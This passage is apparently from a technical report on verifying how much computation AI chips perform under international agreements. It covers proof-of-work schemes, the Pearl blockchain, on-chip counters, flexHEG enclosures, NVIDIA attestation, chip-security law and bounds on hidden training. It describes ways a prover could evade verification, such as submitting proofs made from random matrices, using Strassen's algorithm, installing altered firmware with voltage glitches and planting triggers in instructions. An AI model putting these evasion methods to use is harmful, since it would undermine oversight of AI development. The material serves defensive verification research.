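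ProgPoW keeps Ethash's large dataset and adds a random sequence of arithmetic operations and reads from a small, fast cache. The sequence changes every ten blocks, or about every two minutes. Each miner's computer generates the new program, compiles it and sends it to the GPU. A chip wired for one sequence would be useless after about two minutes, so an ASIC has to be programmable, as a GPU is. The short interval also prevents miners from optimising each program by hand, which they might manage if each program lasted five days, as an Ethash dataset does.

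According to the designers, an ASIC could then gain an advantage only by removing the graphics functions and floating-point arithmetic and adding a few tailored instructions. They estimate the total advantage at a factor of 1.1 to 1.2.

Ethereum's developers wanted an independent check on such claims before adopting the algorithm. The audit's goals included estimating how long a ProgPoW ASIC would take to build and how much more efficient the first generation would be, according to the security consultancy Least Authority (2019). *ProgPoW Audit Delay Issue* reports that a partner who specialised in ASICs withdrew early from the hardware part of the audit. Bob Rao, a former Intel Fellow, did that part instead.

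*ProgPoW The Ethereum Community Speaks* (Jameson, 2020) collects the arguments that followed. Supporters cited both audits' conclusion that ProgPoW significantly improved on Ethash. Opponents replied that the auditors also expected future hardware advances to give ASICs a lead that GPUs might not be able to match. The factor of 1.1 to 1.2 is still the designers' own estimate, so a verifier shouldn't treat it as an audited limit.

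The audits also covered a shortcut called *light evaluation*. Miners generate the large dataset from a much smaller one, with each large entry depending on 256 small ones. A chip that holds the small dataset could recalculate entries as needed instead of reading them from external memory, which would defeat the purpose of the memory requirement. Least Authority suggested raising 256 to 512 so that recalculation would require more computation. The designers advised against changing the audited code because they thought nobody could exploit the shortcut in Ethash for years, or perhaps ever in ProgPoW.

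After the audits, an outside researcher found another way around the memory requirement, and the designers then found a third. The researcher's method, much like AsicBoost, requires creating many variants of a block header, which the designers say Ethereum doesn't allow. They consider the method they found too slow to help an ASIC. They add that such flaws could "at worst give their deployer an efficiency advantage over other miners". That is a fairly mild outcome for a cryptocurrency, but it is the failure that a verifier of AI compute is trying to prevent.

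In an argument from Jameson's collection, supporters of ProgPoW cited evidence that secret ASICs once did more than half of the mining on Monero, another cryptocurrency, until a rule change shut them out. A verifier could similarly try to detect special hardware by switching to a new task without warning and checking whether the prover slows down. This could expose a chip built for the old task, but not one that is better at all the relevant arithmetic.

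ProgPoW would be a poor challenge for an AI chip because all its arithmetic uses 32-bit integers, which would leave the matrix units idle, as the repeated squaring in the previous section does. The designers' general approach is more useful, and applying it to an AI chip would mean basing the challenge on matrix multiplication.

### A proof made from matrix multiplication

The matrix challenge in the previous section used random matrices, so the operator got nothing useful out of it. Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, try to turn the operator's own multiplications into a proof of work. The operator chooses two matrices $A$ and $B$, perhaps from a step of AI training. It should get both the ordinary product $AB$ and evidence that it did the work, with little more computation than the multiplication alone requires.

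Letting the operator choose the matrices creates an obvious problem, because it could choose matrices full of zeros. The researchers therefore add unpredictable noise. The operator multiplies

$$C' = (A+E)(B+F),$$

where $E$ and $F$ come from a hash of $A$, $B$ and a fresh random seed. The operator has to fix its matrices before it knows the noise, so it can't choose matrices that cancel it.

If every entry of $E$ and $F$ were independently random, removing the noise would take too much computation. To recover $AB$, the operator would have to subtract $AF + E(B+F)$, which takes two more full multiplications. An honest operator would do three multiplications for each proof, while a cheat who didn't need $AB$ would do only one.

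#### Noise that is cheap to remove

The solution is to use noise of low *rank*. For matrices with $n$ rows and columns, the seed determines four thin matrices: $E_L$ and $F_L$ with $n$ rows and $r$ columns, and $E_R$ and $F_R$ with $r$ rows and $n$ columns. The noise is then $E = E_L E_R$ and $F = F_L F_R$. Every entry still looks random, but the matrices have a simple structure that makes multiplying by them cheap. The operator recovers the useful product as

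$$AB = C' - \big[(A F_L)F_R + E_L\big(E_R(B + F_L F_R)\big)\big].$$

The bracket contains five multiplications with a thin matrix, each of which takes $n^2 r$ multiply-adds. For $n = 4{,}096$ and $r = 64$, the cost of removing the noise relative to the ordinary multiplication is

$$\frac{5n^2r}{n^3} = \frac{5r}{n} = \frac{5\times 64}{4{,}096} \approx 7.8\%.$$

Creating $E$ and $F$ takes two more such multiplications, which brings the total to 10.9%. An operator that keeps $F$ in memory can avoid recalculating $F_L F_R$ and reduce the total by 1.6 percentage points. The relative overhead falls as the matrices grow.

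#### Hashing the steps instead of the answer

Low-rank noise again lets a cheat save work by using matrices of zeros. If $A$ and $B$ are both zero, then $C' = EF$, which takes little compute to calculate from the thin matrices. Komargodski and colleagues prevent this by hashing the intermediate steps of the multiplication instead of the final result.

The operator divides both noisy matrices into blocks $r$ entries wide and builds up each block of the result one product at a time:

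$$C'^{(\ell)}_{ij} = C'^{(\ell-1)}_{ij} + A'_{i\ell}B'_{\ell j}, \qquad A' = A+E,\quad B' = B+F.$$

With $n = 4{,}096$ and $r = 64$, this produces $64^3 = 262{,}144$ intermediate blocks. The operator can hash each block and treat it as a lottery ticket that wins if the hash falls below a target. The operator only has to submit the winners, so the verifier doesn't need to check every multiplication. Over a long period, the verifier can use the number of winners to estimate how many blocks the operator calculated. With 10,000 winners, the random error in this estimate is about 1%.

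An operator who cheats by using zero matrices now gains little. After each step, the operator can summarise the partial result in one small block, but still has to expand it into all the intermediate blocks. Each expansion takes about $n^2r$ multiply-adds, and there are $n/r$ steps, so the total is $n^3$, the same as for an honest operator.

#### The measured cost

Counting multiply-adds underestimates the extra time. Komargodski and Weinstein (2026), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, a later version of the paper, timed the scheme in int8 on five matrix multiplications with dimensions taken from large language models. With rank 64, all seven thin multiplications should add 2.4% to 3.7% to the operation count for these matrices, but the proof added 7.8% to 34.3% to the running time compared with NVIDIA's standard library.

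Some of the difference comes from hashing, and some probably comes from memory traffic. A thin multiplication with rank 64 performs about 128 operations for each byte of the large matrix it reads. An A100 can perform about 300 int8 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so its matrix units would be idle for more than half of this step.

The tests also show how much the expected time depends on the software used to set it. For the largest multiplication, NVIDIA's library took 26.2 milliseconds, and the int8 routine from vLLM, a popular program for running language models, took 41.7. Doing the multiplication with the full proof took 28.3. A verifier who based the expected time on the vLLM routine would therefore allow the prover almost 50% more time than it needed.

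### What the hardness conjecture rules out

Nobody has proved that a cheat must do as much work as an honest operator. The scheme relies on a conjecture about the intermediate blocks. Let $n^{\omega_r}$ be the time that the fastest method takes to multiply an $n \times r$ matrix by an $r \times n$ one. The conjecture states that no algorithm can calculate all the intermediate blocks in the product of two random matrices of rank $r$ in time

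$$o\!\left(\frac{n^{\omega_r+1}}{r}\right).$$

The little-$o$ notation means no method beats the expression in brackets by a factor that keeps growing as the matrices get larger. With ordinary multiplication, $n^{\omega_r}$ is $n^2r$ and the expression is $n^3$.

The argument for the conjecture is that each block depends on the product of two blocks that look completely random, so there seems to be no shortcut for computing any single block. However, the blocks are related because the noise has low rank. Komargodski and colleagues believe that exploiting these relations would take as much work as the multiplication itself, but the problem is new and researchers have had little time to attack it. The claimed limit for MinRoot, the delay function in the previous section, failed after only three days of expert scrutiny.

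Even if the conjecture is true, it allows a cheat to be faster by a constant factor, as the 2026 version makes explicit. If an honest operator wins with probability $\varepsilon$ after a full multiplication, a cheat that does a fraction $q$ of the work wins with probability less than $Cq\varepsilon$, where $C is a constant$, plus a negligible chance of guessing. The paper doesn't give a value for $C$. If $C$ were 2, a cheat could do half the work and still win as often as an honest operator. A factor of 2 hardly matters in the asymptotic theory of algorithms, but a prover could use it to free half of its credited time.

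Strassen's algorithm already provides one such factor. The inventory includes working hardware and software for it, so Komargodski and colleagues make too strong a claim, at least for Strassen's algorithm, when they call fast multiplication methods "unlikely to be practical on any imaginable hardware". A prover could apply the algorithm inside each 64-by-64 block. In exact integer arithmetic, the intermediate blocks and their hashes would match those from the ordinary method, so the proof would not reveal that the chip had skipped any multiplications. A chip built for fast inner products could skip even more in the same way.

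### Speed, energy and work on the side

A verifier can use a valid set of proofs to estimate how much matrix multiplication the prover did, measured against a baseline algorithm, but not how much time or energy the work took. A chip that is secretly faster or more efficient can therefore produce the expected number of proofs with time or energy to spare.

The proofs also don't cover multiplications that the prover ran without making proofs. Suppose the example cluster submits enough winners to account for $6.5\times10^{24}$ int8 operations in a month, which is 40% of its int8 ceiling. Ordinary A100s running at their peak could have performed another $9.7\times10^{24}$ without proofs, and chips that were secretly twice as fast could have performed another $2.6\times10^{25}$. As with re-execution, the verifier still needs the chip's peak rate to calculate a maximum.

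A verifier could demand that a chip produce proofs at close to its full speed at all times. Like the timing challenges in the previous section, this one would depend on a correct estimate of the chip's speed. Unlike them, it would let an honest operator meet much of the demand with its normal work instead of stopping for artificial tasks.

Normal work can't supply proofs all the time, though. Komargodski and colleagues estimate that matrix multiplication makes up at least 50%, and often 70–80%, of the computation in training neural networks. If it takes 75% of the running time, an honest operator's chips produce no proofs for the other quarter, and a prover that found a faster way to do the remaining steps could use the time saved.

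The number format is a larger obstacle. The scheme needs exact arithmetic, but most training uses floating-point numbers, which involve rounding errors. Komargodski and Weinstein list a version for real numbers, with such errors, as an open problem. A Rubin chip producing int8 proofs at full speed would perform less than 1% as many operations per second as it could in NVFP4, so a verifier could learn very little from the proofs about what the chip could do.

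As a possible starting point for floating-point work, the researchers suggest rotating the matrices instead of adding noise. With a random rotation $R$, the operator multiplies $AR$ by $R^{\top}B$. The rotations scramble the intermediate blocks but cancel in the final product, so there is no noise to remove. In the simplest form, the extra computation grows only as $n^2\log n$. The method fails for matrices of low rank, such as all-zero matrices, so the operator would have to show that its matrices are suitable. The method also relies on a less familiar conjecture, and the researchers leave practical tests to future work.

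### Measurements on the Pearl network

The Pearl blockchain already uses the matrix-multiplication proof. Its promoters advertise that the same GPU cycles can both run AI models and earn the network's currency. In a preprint, *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Basu (2026) concludes that the network "produces zero useful AI computation".

Pearl's software checks that the matrix entries lie between −64 and 64, that they match the miner's earlier commitment, that the recalculated block is correct and that its hash meets the target. It doesn't check where the matrices came from. Basu wrote a mining program that multiplies random matrices and does no AI work. A *mining pool*, which combines the efforts of many miners and divides the rewards, accepted 44 of the program's results. This part of the study is convincing, although it confirms behaviour the proof's designers had already acknowledged.

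To find out what other miners were doing, Basu examined the most widely used mining program and 8,012 machines in one large pool. The machines' speeds suggested that they all had GPUs capable of running AI models. The program contained 4,803 readable pieces of text related to mining and none that named common AI software. While running, it used 2.7 to 3.7 gigabytes of GPU memory, far less than the 16 to 40 gigabytes Basu would expect from a language model doing multiplications of that size.

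This is good evidence that the program did no AI work, but it doesn't establish that the whole network did none. The pool accounts for only about 21% of the network's computing power. Basu acknowledges that a search for readable text is inconclusive, because a developer can remove or disguise the text. Pearl also provides software that can combine mining with a language model, and some miners outside the pool may use it. It would be safer to conclude that the pool Basu studied did little or no useful computation than that the whole network did none.

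Basu considers two defences of Pearl. The first is that its white paper plans a marketplace in which customers would supply the matrices. The second is that Together AI, which rents out computing power, offers a discounted AI model supported by mining revenue. Basu replies that the marketplace doesn't exist yet, and that Together AI runs the discounted model on its own GPUs, separately from the miners. Both replies are reasonable, but Pearl's miners could still do useful work later if it paid. It doesn't seem to pay at present, since Basu estimates that running a language model alongside the mining would reduce a miner's output by 10–30%.

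A verifier needs to know which work produced the proofs, even if that work need not be useful. A prover could generate proofs with random matrices and present them as evidence of a declared training run. Statistical tests on the matrices would probably not prevent this. Basu found that *kurtosis*, a measure of how often extreme values occur, easily distinguishes commonly used random matrices (1.79) from simulated AI weights (3.33). But drawing the random entries from a bell curve raised their kurtosis to 2.97, enough to pass a simple test, and added almost no overhead.

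Unlike Pearl, an inspector can demand the records of the declared run. Each winning proof commits the prover to two particular matrices, so the inspector can re-run the corresponding step from a saved checkpoint and check that the same matrices appear. The winners are a random sample of the blocks that the prover hashed, so a few dozen checks would probably catch a prover that used random matrices for a tenth of its proofs.

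Basu's program also ran on several kinds of chip, which gives a rough idea of how much the speed of this proof depends on the hardware:

| Hardware | Blocks per second |
|---|---|
| AMD MI300X (data-centre GPU) | 10,600,000 |
| NVIDIA RTX 3090 (consumer GPU) | 2,850,000 |
| Apple M2 (computer processor with a built-in GPU) | 21,693 |
| AMD EPYC (eight processor cores) | 1,283 |

Part of the variation is due to software. On the same RTX 3090, the most widely used mining program reached 3,290,000 blocks per second, 15% more than Basu's. The proofs have the same form whichever chip produced them, so a verifier who received them at a rate of 10.6 million blocks per second couldn't tell whether the prover had used one MI300X or about four RTX 3090s.

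## Building limits and counters into the chip

Every method so far involves observing a chip from outside or giving it a task, and relies on an assumption about the chip's efficiency. A chipmaker could remove some of these assumptions by building in a counter that reports how many operations the chip executed, or a lock that holds the chip to a known speed. No chip on sale appears to have a counter that a verifier could trust if a determined state tried to tamper with it. The newest data-centre chips contain some of the necessary parts, including signed firmware and a cryptographic identity that is hard to forge.

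### What a counter has to report

In the earlier example, a prover declares $3.2\times10^{24}$ operations at 40% utilisation while its chips run at 55%. A trusted operation counter would read about $4.4\times10^{24}$, so the verifier could see the extra $1.2\times10^{24}$ operations without knowing the chips' top speed or energy use.

A single total would leave other gaps open, so a counter needs to report at least four things:

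| Reading | Gap it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operations executed, by number format | The verifier no longer infers operations from time or energy | Circuits outside the counter's reach; what the operations were for |
| Clock speed | Running above the rated speed; the unknown clock in the power bound | Operations per cycle |
| Active processor blocks | Turning disabled blocks back on | How much each block does per cycle |
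| Bytes moved to and from memory | False batch sizes | Transfers inside the chip |

The memory reading is useful alongside the operation count because operations per byte rise with batch size. A prover that declared batches of 16 requests but ran batches of 64 would report about four times the expected operations per byte.

These readings let the verifier count operations without relying on the chips' speed or energy use, but they don't show how many operations the declared work needed. A prover whose chips have enough memory to avoid recomputation could claim the extra operations allowed for it and use them on a hidden model, and the counter's total would match the claim. To rule this out, the verifier also needs a record of which programs ran.

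*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could report such readings. The chip generates a pair of cryptographic keys, and the verifier receives the public one. A protected part of the chip then signs each reading with the private key, so the verifier can check that the reading came from that chip and that nobody has altered it.

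One proposal is to count clock cycles. A cycle count is simple, but the verifier must still assume how much the chip does in each cycle. An A100 with all its cores busy can execute 221,184 fp16 operations per cycle, or twice as many int8 operations, but it executes none while waiting for data.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that the meter covers every circuit capable of arithmetic. The verifier would have to confirm that by imaging sample chips. The signature doesn't reveal chips that the prover leaves out of its reports either, so the verifier still needs an inventory of the site.

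### Where to put the counter

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three designs. The cheapest would use the performance counters already in NVIDIA's H100, which track operations, instructions, memory accesses and power. Ansari considers this design the weakest against an adversary because the counters are meant for debugging and can be accessed through firmware.

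Another design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block has an allowance that falls as the chip works, and the block halts part of the chip when its allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would add about 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one, but the blocks don't share a protective shell.

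The last design puts a separate processor beside the AI chip and encloses both. This design is easier to protect physically, but the processor becomes a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much the design would slow the chip. Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic rules, where operators cooperate, and enclosed processors for international agreements.

### The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee

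The enclosed design comes from the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG). Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose flexHEG in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for the British research agency ARIA, and Petrie and Aarne (2025) work out the engineering in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

The *secure enclosure* surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the added processor. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. If someone cuts the conducting mesh in the wall of a tamper-responsive enclosure, the device immediately erases its secret keys or destroys the chip, for instance by discharging a capacitor through it. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for verification, because a prover would have to open many enclosures without leaving a trace. They also say that states can probably defeat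 today's best enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. An enclosure for AI chips must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, which makes it harder to design.

The *guarantee processor* is a small chip with an open design that monitors the AI chip and signs statements about what it did. In the strongest version, it controls an *interlock*, a gate that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the AI chip. The most promising place to add an interlock to existing servers is the network card. But in NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, 72 chips can exchange data over direct links that bypass the card, so a hidden job that fits in one rack could avoid the interlock. The card may also be able to read the chip's memory, though a sophisticated prover might falsify what the card reads.

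The operator also declares a *computation graph*, which lists each operation on each block of data and each transfer between chips. An entry can include the matrix sizes and the number format. The operator can submit the whole graph in advance or declare each step as it happens. The second option suits models whose next step depends on the data.

The guarantee processor checks the graph by recomputing random samples of the results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be as powerful as one of the 192 cores on NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, so it could recheck about 0.5% of the work. They estimate that the log would grow by 10 kilobytes per second for each chip, or about 26 gigabytes a month. They assume ten steps per second, which looks low because the largest multiplication that Komargodski and Weinstein timed took only 26 milliseconds, and a chip could do almost 40 of those in a second.

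#### Counting across many chips

Training spreads one model over thousands of chips, so the proposal includes a way to count all the operations behind a result:

1. Each chip restarts with empty memory, and its interlock creates a new ID and sets the operation counter to zero.
2. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches a log of every chip that contributed and how many operations each had performed.
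3. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log, and keeps the higher number for chips already in it.

Keeping a separate log entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips passed along only a running total, A would add its own 2,000 to the 3,000 it received and report 5,000. Separate entries would show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A log covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

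A prover could try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as new data. The interlock therefore hashes incoming data, and the rules can require an auditor to confirm where the data came from or impose a delay before the chips can use it. If each run is limited to $10^{26}$ operations and the chips cannot use outside data for three months after it arrives, reaching $10^{27}$ operations would take ten runs and more than two years of waiting.

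This procedure measures the computation behind one model, but compute accounting requires the total for a site. If a chip never sends out the results of some work, that work may not appear in any other chip's log, so the verifier would have to collect the final count from every chip, including those the prover says were idle.

### Executed operations or inferred ones

The flexHEG proposal doesn't settle whether the counter records executed operations or infers them. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock has a count for its own chip, and suggest that it could come from performance counters, the code of the programs that ran, or power draw. The choice determines which hidden features would distort the count:

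| Hidden feature | Performance counters | Program code | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many operations per cycle | Correct if the counters cover the extra circuits | Correct | Correct if energy per operation is unchanged |
| Half the energy per operation | Correct | Correct | Half the true number |
| Array that skips multiplications | Too low if they count physical multiplications | Correct if it counts by matrix size | Probably too low |
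| Undocumented instruction | Missed if its circuits have no counter | No known value to assign | Energy included, but at an assumed rate |

Counting physical multiplications is therefore not always best. Suppose the prover's chips have arrays for two levels of Strassen's algorithm. They complete the declared $3.2\times10^{24}$ operations with only $2.45\times10^{24}$, and the prover uses the saved $0.75\times10^{24}$ for hidden work. A physical count would match the declared $3.2\times10^{24}$. A count based on the size of each matrix would count both jobs at the standard rate, giving about $4.2\times10^{24}$, which would reveal the hidden work.

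A count based on program code can be too low, because the chip may do more than the code describes. The guarantee processor could reject any instruction that isn't on an approved list, but a colluding vendor could make an approved instruction do extra work when the data contain a secret trigger. Recomputing samples of the declared results would not reveal the extra work, because those results would be correct.

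The interlock gives some protection even then. Chips that share a hidden training run have to exchange large amounts of data. If the interlock releases only data that the declared graph accounts for, the chips can't easily cooperate on undeclared work. For a verifier worried about unusual hardware, this may be the most useful part of the proposal, because it doesn't depend on any estimate of the chip's speed. This protection requires an interlock on every link between chips, which a network card alone doesn't provide.

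### Locks on the clock and number formats

A lock restricts what a chip can do instead of recording what it did. A clock limit would stop the prover from running the chip above its rated speed. Fixing the clock at a single value would also remove the uncertainty that kept the power bound near 1 after re-execution. But a clock lock doesn't restrict operations per cycle, so a chip with hidden multipliers would keep the advantage they provide. A fixed clock would also prevent honest operators from slowing their chips to save energy, and a chip that overheated might have to stop.

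Disabling short number formats reduces how much hidden work fits into unexplained time. If a Rubin chip could run only fp16, an hour of spare time would be enough for about a ninth of the operations it could otherwise perform in NVFP4. The prover could still store 4-bit numbers and multiply them on the fp16 circuits, but the arithmetic would be no faster than with fp16 numbers. The restriction would also slow honest developers considerably, because they use short formats for speed too. Allowing the chip to use a short format only for jobs declared in that format would slow them less.

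The chipmaker could make either lock permanent with microscopic fuses, or put it in firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip's components. A firmware lock is easier to correct but easier to remove. With *secure boot*, the chip checks the manufacturer's signature before running firmware, and *rollback protection* makes it refuse older versions, which may have known flaws. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack is to install altered firmware and disturb the chip's voltage just as the chip checks the signature. Signatures also don't help if the manufacturer secretly signs a special version for the prover.

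### What attestation proves

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can already prove to an outsider which firmware they are running. NVIDIA introduced this *attestation* with the H100, as part of a feature that protects a customer's data from whoever runs the server. Much of the system is proprietary, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how it works in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip at the factory. On request, the chip produces a report of 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It signs the report with a key that depends on both the factory secret and the firmware. The customer's software verifies the signature, checks with NVIDIA's servers whether the certificates are still valid, and compares the hashes with reference values from NVIDIA.

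If everything matches, the customer has good evidence that the device is a genuine NVIDIA chip with approved firmware and settings. The attestation report doesn't measure how many operations the chip performs per second or per joule. If NVIDIA had built a hidden double-speed mode into every H100, the reference hashes would cover any firmware that supported it, and every chip would pass. An advantage built entirely into the circuits wouldn't have to change the hashes.

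Attestation can still support a lock or a counter. If inspectors have examined a firmware version and confirmed that it limits an H100's clock to a particular speed, they can use a matching hash to verify that the same version is installed on a chip they have never opened. They would need NVIDIA's cooperation to examine the firmware, since most of the relevant code is closed.

The protected mode may even hinder a verifier. Gu and colleagues tried to read 4.2 million locations in the H100's control registers from the host server. About 8% returned a non-zero value in normal mode, but only 0.02% did in protected mode. Hiding the chip's internal state makes sense when the feature protects a customer from the server's operator. In compute verification, however, the prover may be both the customer and the operator, and hiding that state from outsiders may help the prover.

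### Maturity and lead times

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari rates both on-chip metering and governance-grade attestation on AI chips as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. O'Gara and colleagues treat the basic choices as open research questions, including which readings to use for compute accounting, how to make them resist manipulation, and how to extend protected execution across many GPUs.

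Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype, but it measures power from outside the chip, so a count based on it would still depend on an assumed energy per operation. The prototype therefore doesn't seem to conflict with Ansari's rating.

The table compares published lead times with informal estimates from an online forum, whose writer had spoken to semiconductor companies.

| Change | Published estimates | Forum estimates |
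|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 2–4 years for a full flexHEG system, if it fits easily into current hardware (Petrie and Aarne) | A few weeks to two months |
| Boards and added parts | The same 2–4 years; 1–3 years for a tamper-evident enclosure alone (Petrie and Aarne) | A few months to add a small controller |
| Silicon | 1–4 years to change all leading designs, then 2.7–3.9 years to displace older chips (Petrie and Aarne); 1.5–4 years of development, then 4 years of deployment (Ansari, citing earlier work) | More than two years |

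The forum estimates are shorter mainly because they cover only the change to the product. They assume a working design already exists and leave out the years in which older chips remain useful. If chipmakers began work at the end of 2026, Petrie and Aarne's estimate for silicon would give a date between 2030 and 2034. An agreement before then would have to rely on firmware, added parts and measurements from outside the chip.

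Waiting could also make on-chip limits and counters harder to deploy widely. A few companies currently make nearly all advanced AI chips, so a small number of design changes could reach most of the market. Ansari warns that this concentration could weaken in about the time the development work would take.

### Chip-security law and vendor tools in 2026

The main US chip-security bill, the Chip Security Act, deals with where chips are rather than what they do. It would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, but Congress had not yet passed it.

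The Chip Security Act might not require any new hardware. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March, which gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement and counts periodic on-site audits as a security mechanism. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that periodic inspections give smugglers time to move chips. The bill would also have the department study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That study could cover operation counters, but the reported provisions don't mention them.

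The debate over the bill is a reason to be cautious about what industry says is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

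NVIDIA already sells chips that work with a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which it described to developers in May (NVIDIA, 2026). A program on the customer's server collects readings from the GPUs and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud. The readings include utilisation, memory bandwidth, power and location (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). The service was optional at first and can't disable a chip.

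On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence service. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the service can attest Blackwell and Vera Rubin hardware, and that NVIDIA has given no date for enforcing the requirement.

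Fleet Intelligence shows that collecting readings from many chips is practical. However, the readings that these reports list do not include a count of operations by number format, which compute accounting needs. The program also runs on the customer's own server, where a hostile operator might be able to alter readings before they reach NVIDIA.

### Rules that go out of date

The main objection to building rules into chips is that AI changes faster than chips do. A counter designed for the A100 in 2020 would have needed entries for int8 and int4, but not for fp8 or NVFP4, which now provide most of Rubin's speed. A lock on int8 that made sense for the A100 would be almost useless on Rubin, which runs int8 at a sixteenth of its fp16 rate. New algorithms can also change how much each operation accomplishes, so a fixed limit on operations may become too loose.

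The flexHEG proposal puts the rules in software on the guarantee processor, where the parties can update them. An update could change a limit, recognise a new instruction or correct an error in the count, but it couldn't connect a counter to a circuit that the designers left unmonitored. The chip therefore needs to expose more information than today's rules require, which gives the operator more secrets to protect.

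Updates also require trust in whoever approves them. On most devices, the manufacturer alone signs new firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor accept an update only if at least $k$ of $n$ named parties have signed it. Any $k$ parties can then change the rules, and any $n-k+1$ can block a change. With five governments and $k=3$, three could impose restrictions on the other two. With $k=5$, one government could block the repair of a flaw it was exploiting.

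A prover might also refuse to install an update that closes a gap. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could stop the AI chip unless it receives regular updates, for example every three months. This would let the parties that sign updates shut down another country's data centres by withholding the updates. A permanent fallback mode with reduced performance would limit that power, but nobody could then repair a flaw in the fallback without the operator's consent.

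The interval between required updates also determines how long a prover can exploit a flaw after a fix is available. In three months, the example cluster could perform up to $2.4\times10^{25}$ fp16 operations, more than twice the AI Act's threshold.

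## Setting a tolerance and deciding what counts as a violation

Trustworthy operation counters are still years away, so until then a verifier would have to judge compliance from several uncertain estimates. Even combined, these estimates can't show that a prover did no hidden work. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the realistic goal is to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. The verifier therefore has to work out how much hidden work its measurements could miss, and the parties have to agree on how much would count as a violation.

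### Combining the bounds

Uncertainties multiply when they affect the same estimate and the prover can exploit all of them together. For the energy per operation of an A100, the three measured factors and the assumed effect of voltage multiply to about 40. Once the verifier confirms the number format, the remaining three factors multiply to about 3.

When several limits apply to the same hidden work, as the energy and time limits do, the lowest one is the bound. Once the verifier has checked the declarations, it knows the declared utilisation and no longer has to assume the worst value. For example, suppose the verifier has re-run an A100's declared work at a known clock speed. The worst-case bound on hidden work is then 0.34 of the chip's fp16 capacity. If the declared work uses 40% of the peak, the energy limit is 0.30 and the time limit is 1.2, so the bound is 0.30. If it uses 90%, the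 energy limit is 0.35 and the time limit is 0.20, so the bound is 0.20.

The smaller limit is useful only if it is correct, and a second check can't confirm that if it relies on the same assumption. For example, if every A100 had a hidden high-efficiency mode, a verifier that derived both limits from its own A100s would set both too low.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a mode exists and defeats both checks. Otherwise, each check misses a violation 10% of the time, independently of the other. Each check then has a 19% overall chance of missing a violation. A verifier who treated the two as independent would multiply 19% by 19% and expect both to fail 3.6% of the time, but both would actually fail 10.9% of the time.

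Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These may amount to fewer than six independent checks when the violation depends on a secret hardware advantage, because some of them share weaknesses. A chipmaker that helps the prover could undermine both the security features and the reference chips that the verifier uses to interpret sensor readings. Whistleblower programmes and interviews don't depend on how fast the chips are, but both fail if everyone who knows about the advantage keeps it secret.

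### What the bounds mean for a cluster

A verifier can use the power bounds to estimate the minimum time a secret training run would take. The figures below are only an illustration, because nobody has derived a bound for more than one chip. They come from multiplying the bound for one A100 by the example cluster's monthly fp16 capacity of $8.1\times10^{24}$ operations. They leave out uncertainty about shared power supplies and cooling, which would let the prover hide more computation.

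The target is $10^{26}$ operations, the level at which a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report a training run.

| Checks in place | β | Hidden operations per month, 10,000 chips | Months to $10^{26}$, 10,000 chips | Months to $10^{26}$, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter and confirmed fp16 declaration | 1.16 | $9.4\times10^{24}$ | 11 | 1.1 |
| The same, if hidden work must use fp16 | 0.66 | $5.3\times10^{24}$ | 19 | 1.9 |
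| Re-execution at a known clock speed | 0.34 | $2.7\times10^{24}$ | 36 | 3.6 |
| The same, if hidden work must use fp16 | 0.23 | $1.9\times10^{24}$ | 54 | 5.4 |
| All the restrictions described earlier | 0.059 | $4.8\times10^{23}$ | 210 | 21 |

These times are minimums because the bounds assume the prover has every advantage at once. The attack that Kimpson and colleagues carried out against the power meter hid 0.41 of one chip's capacity. At that rate, the 10,000-chip cluster would need about 30 months.

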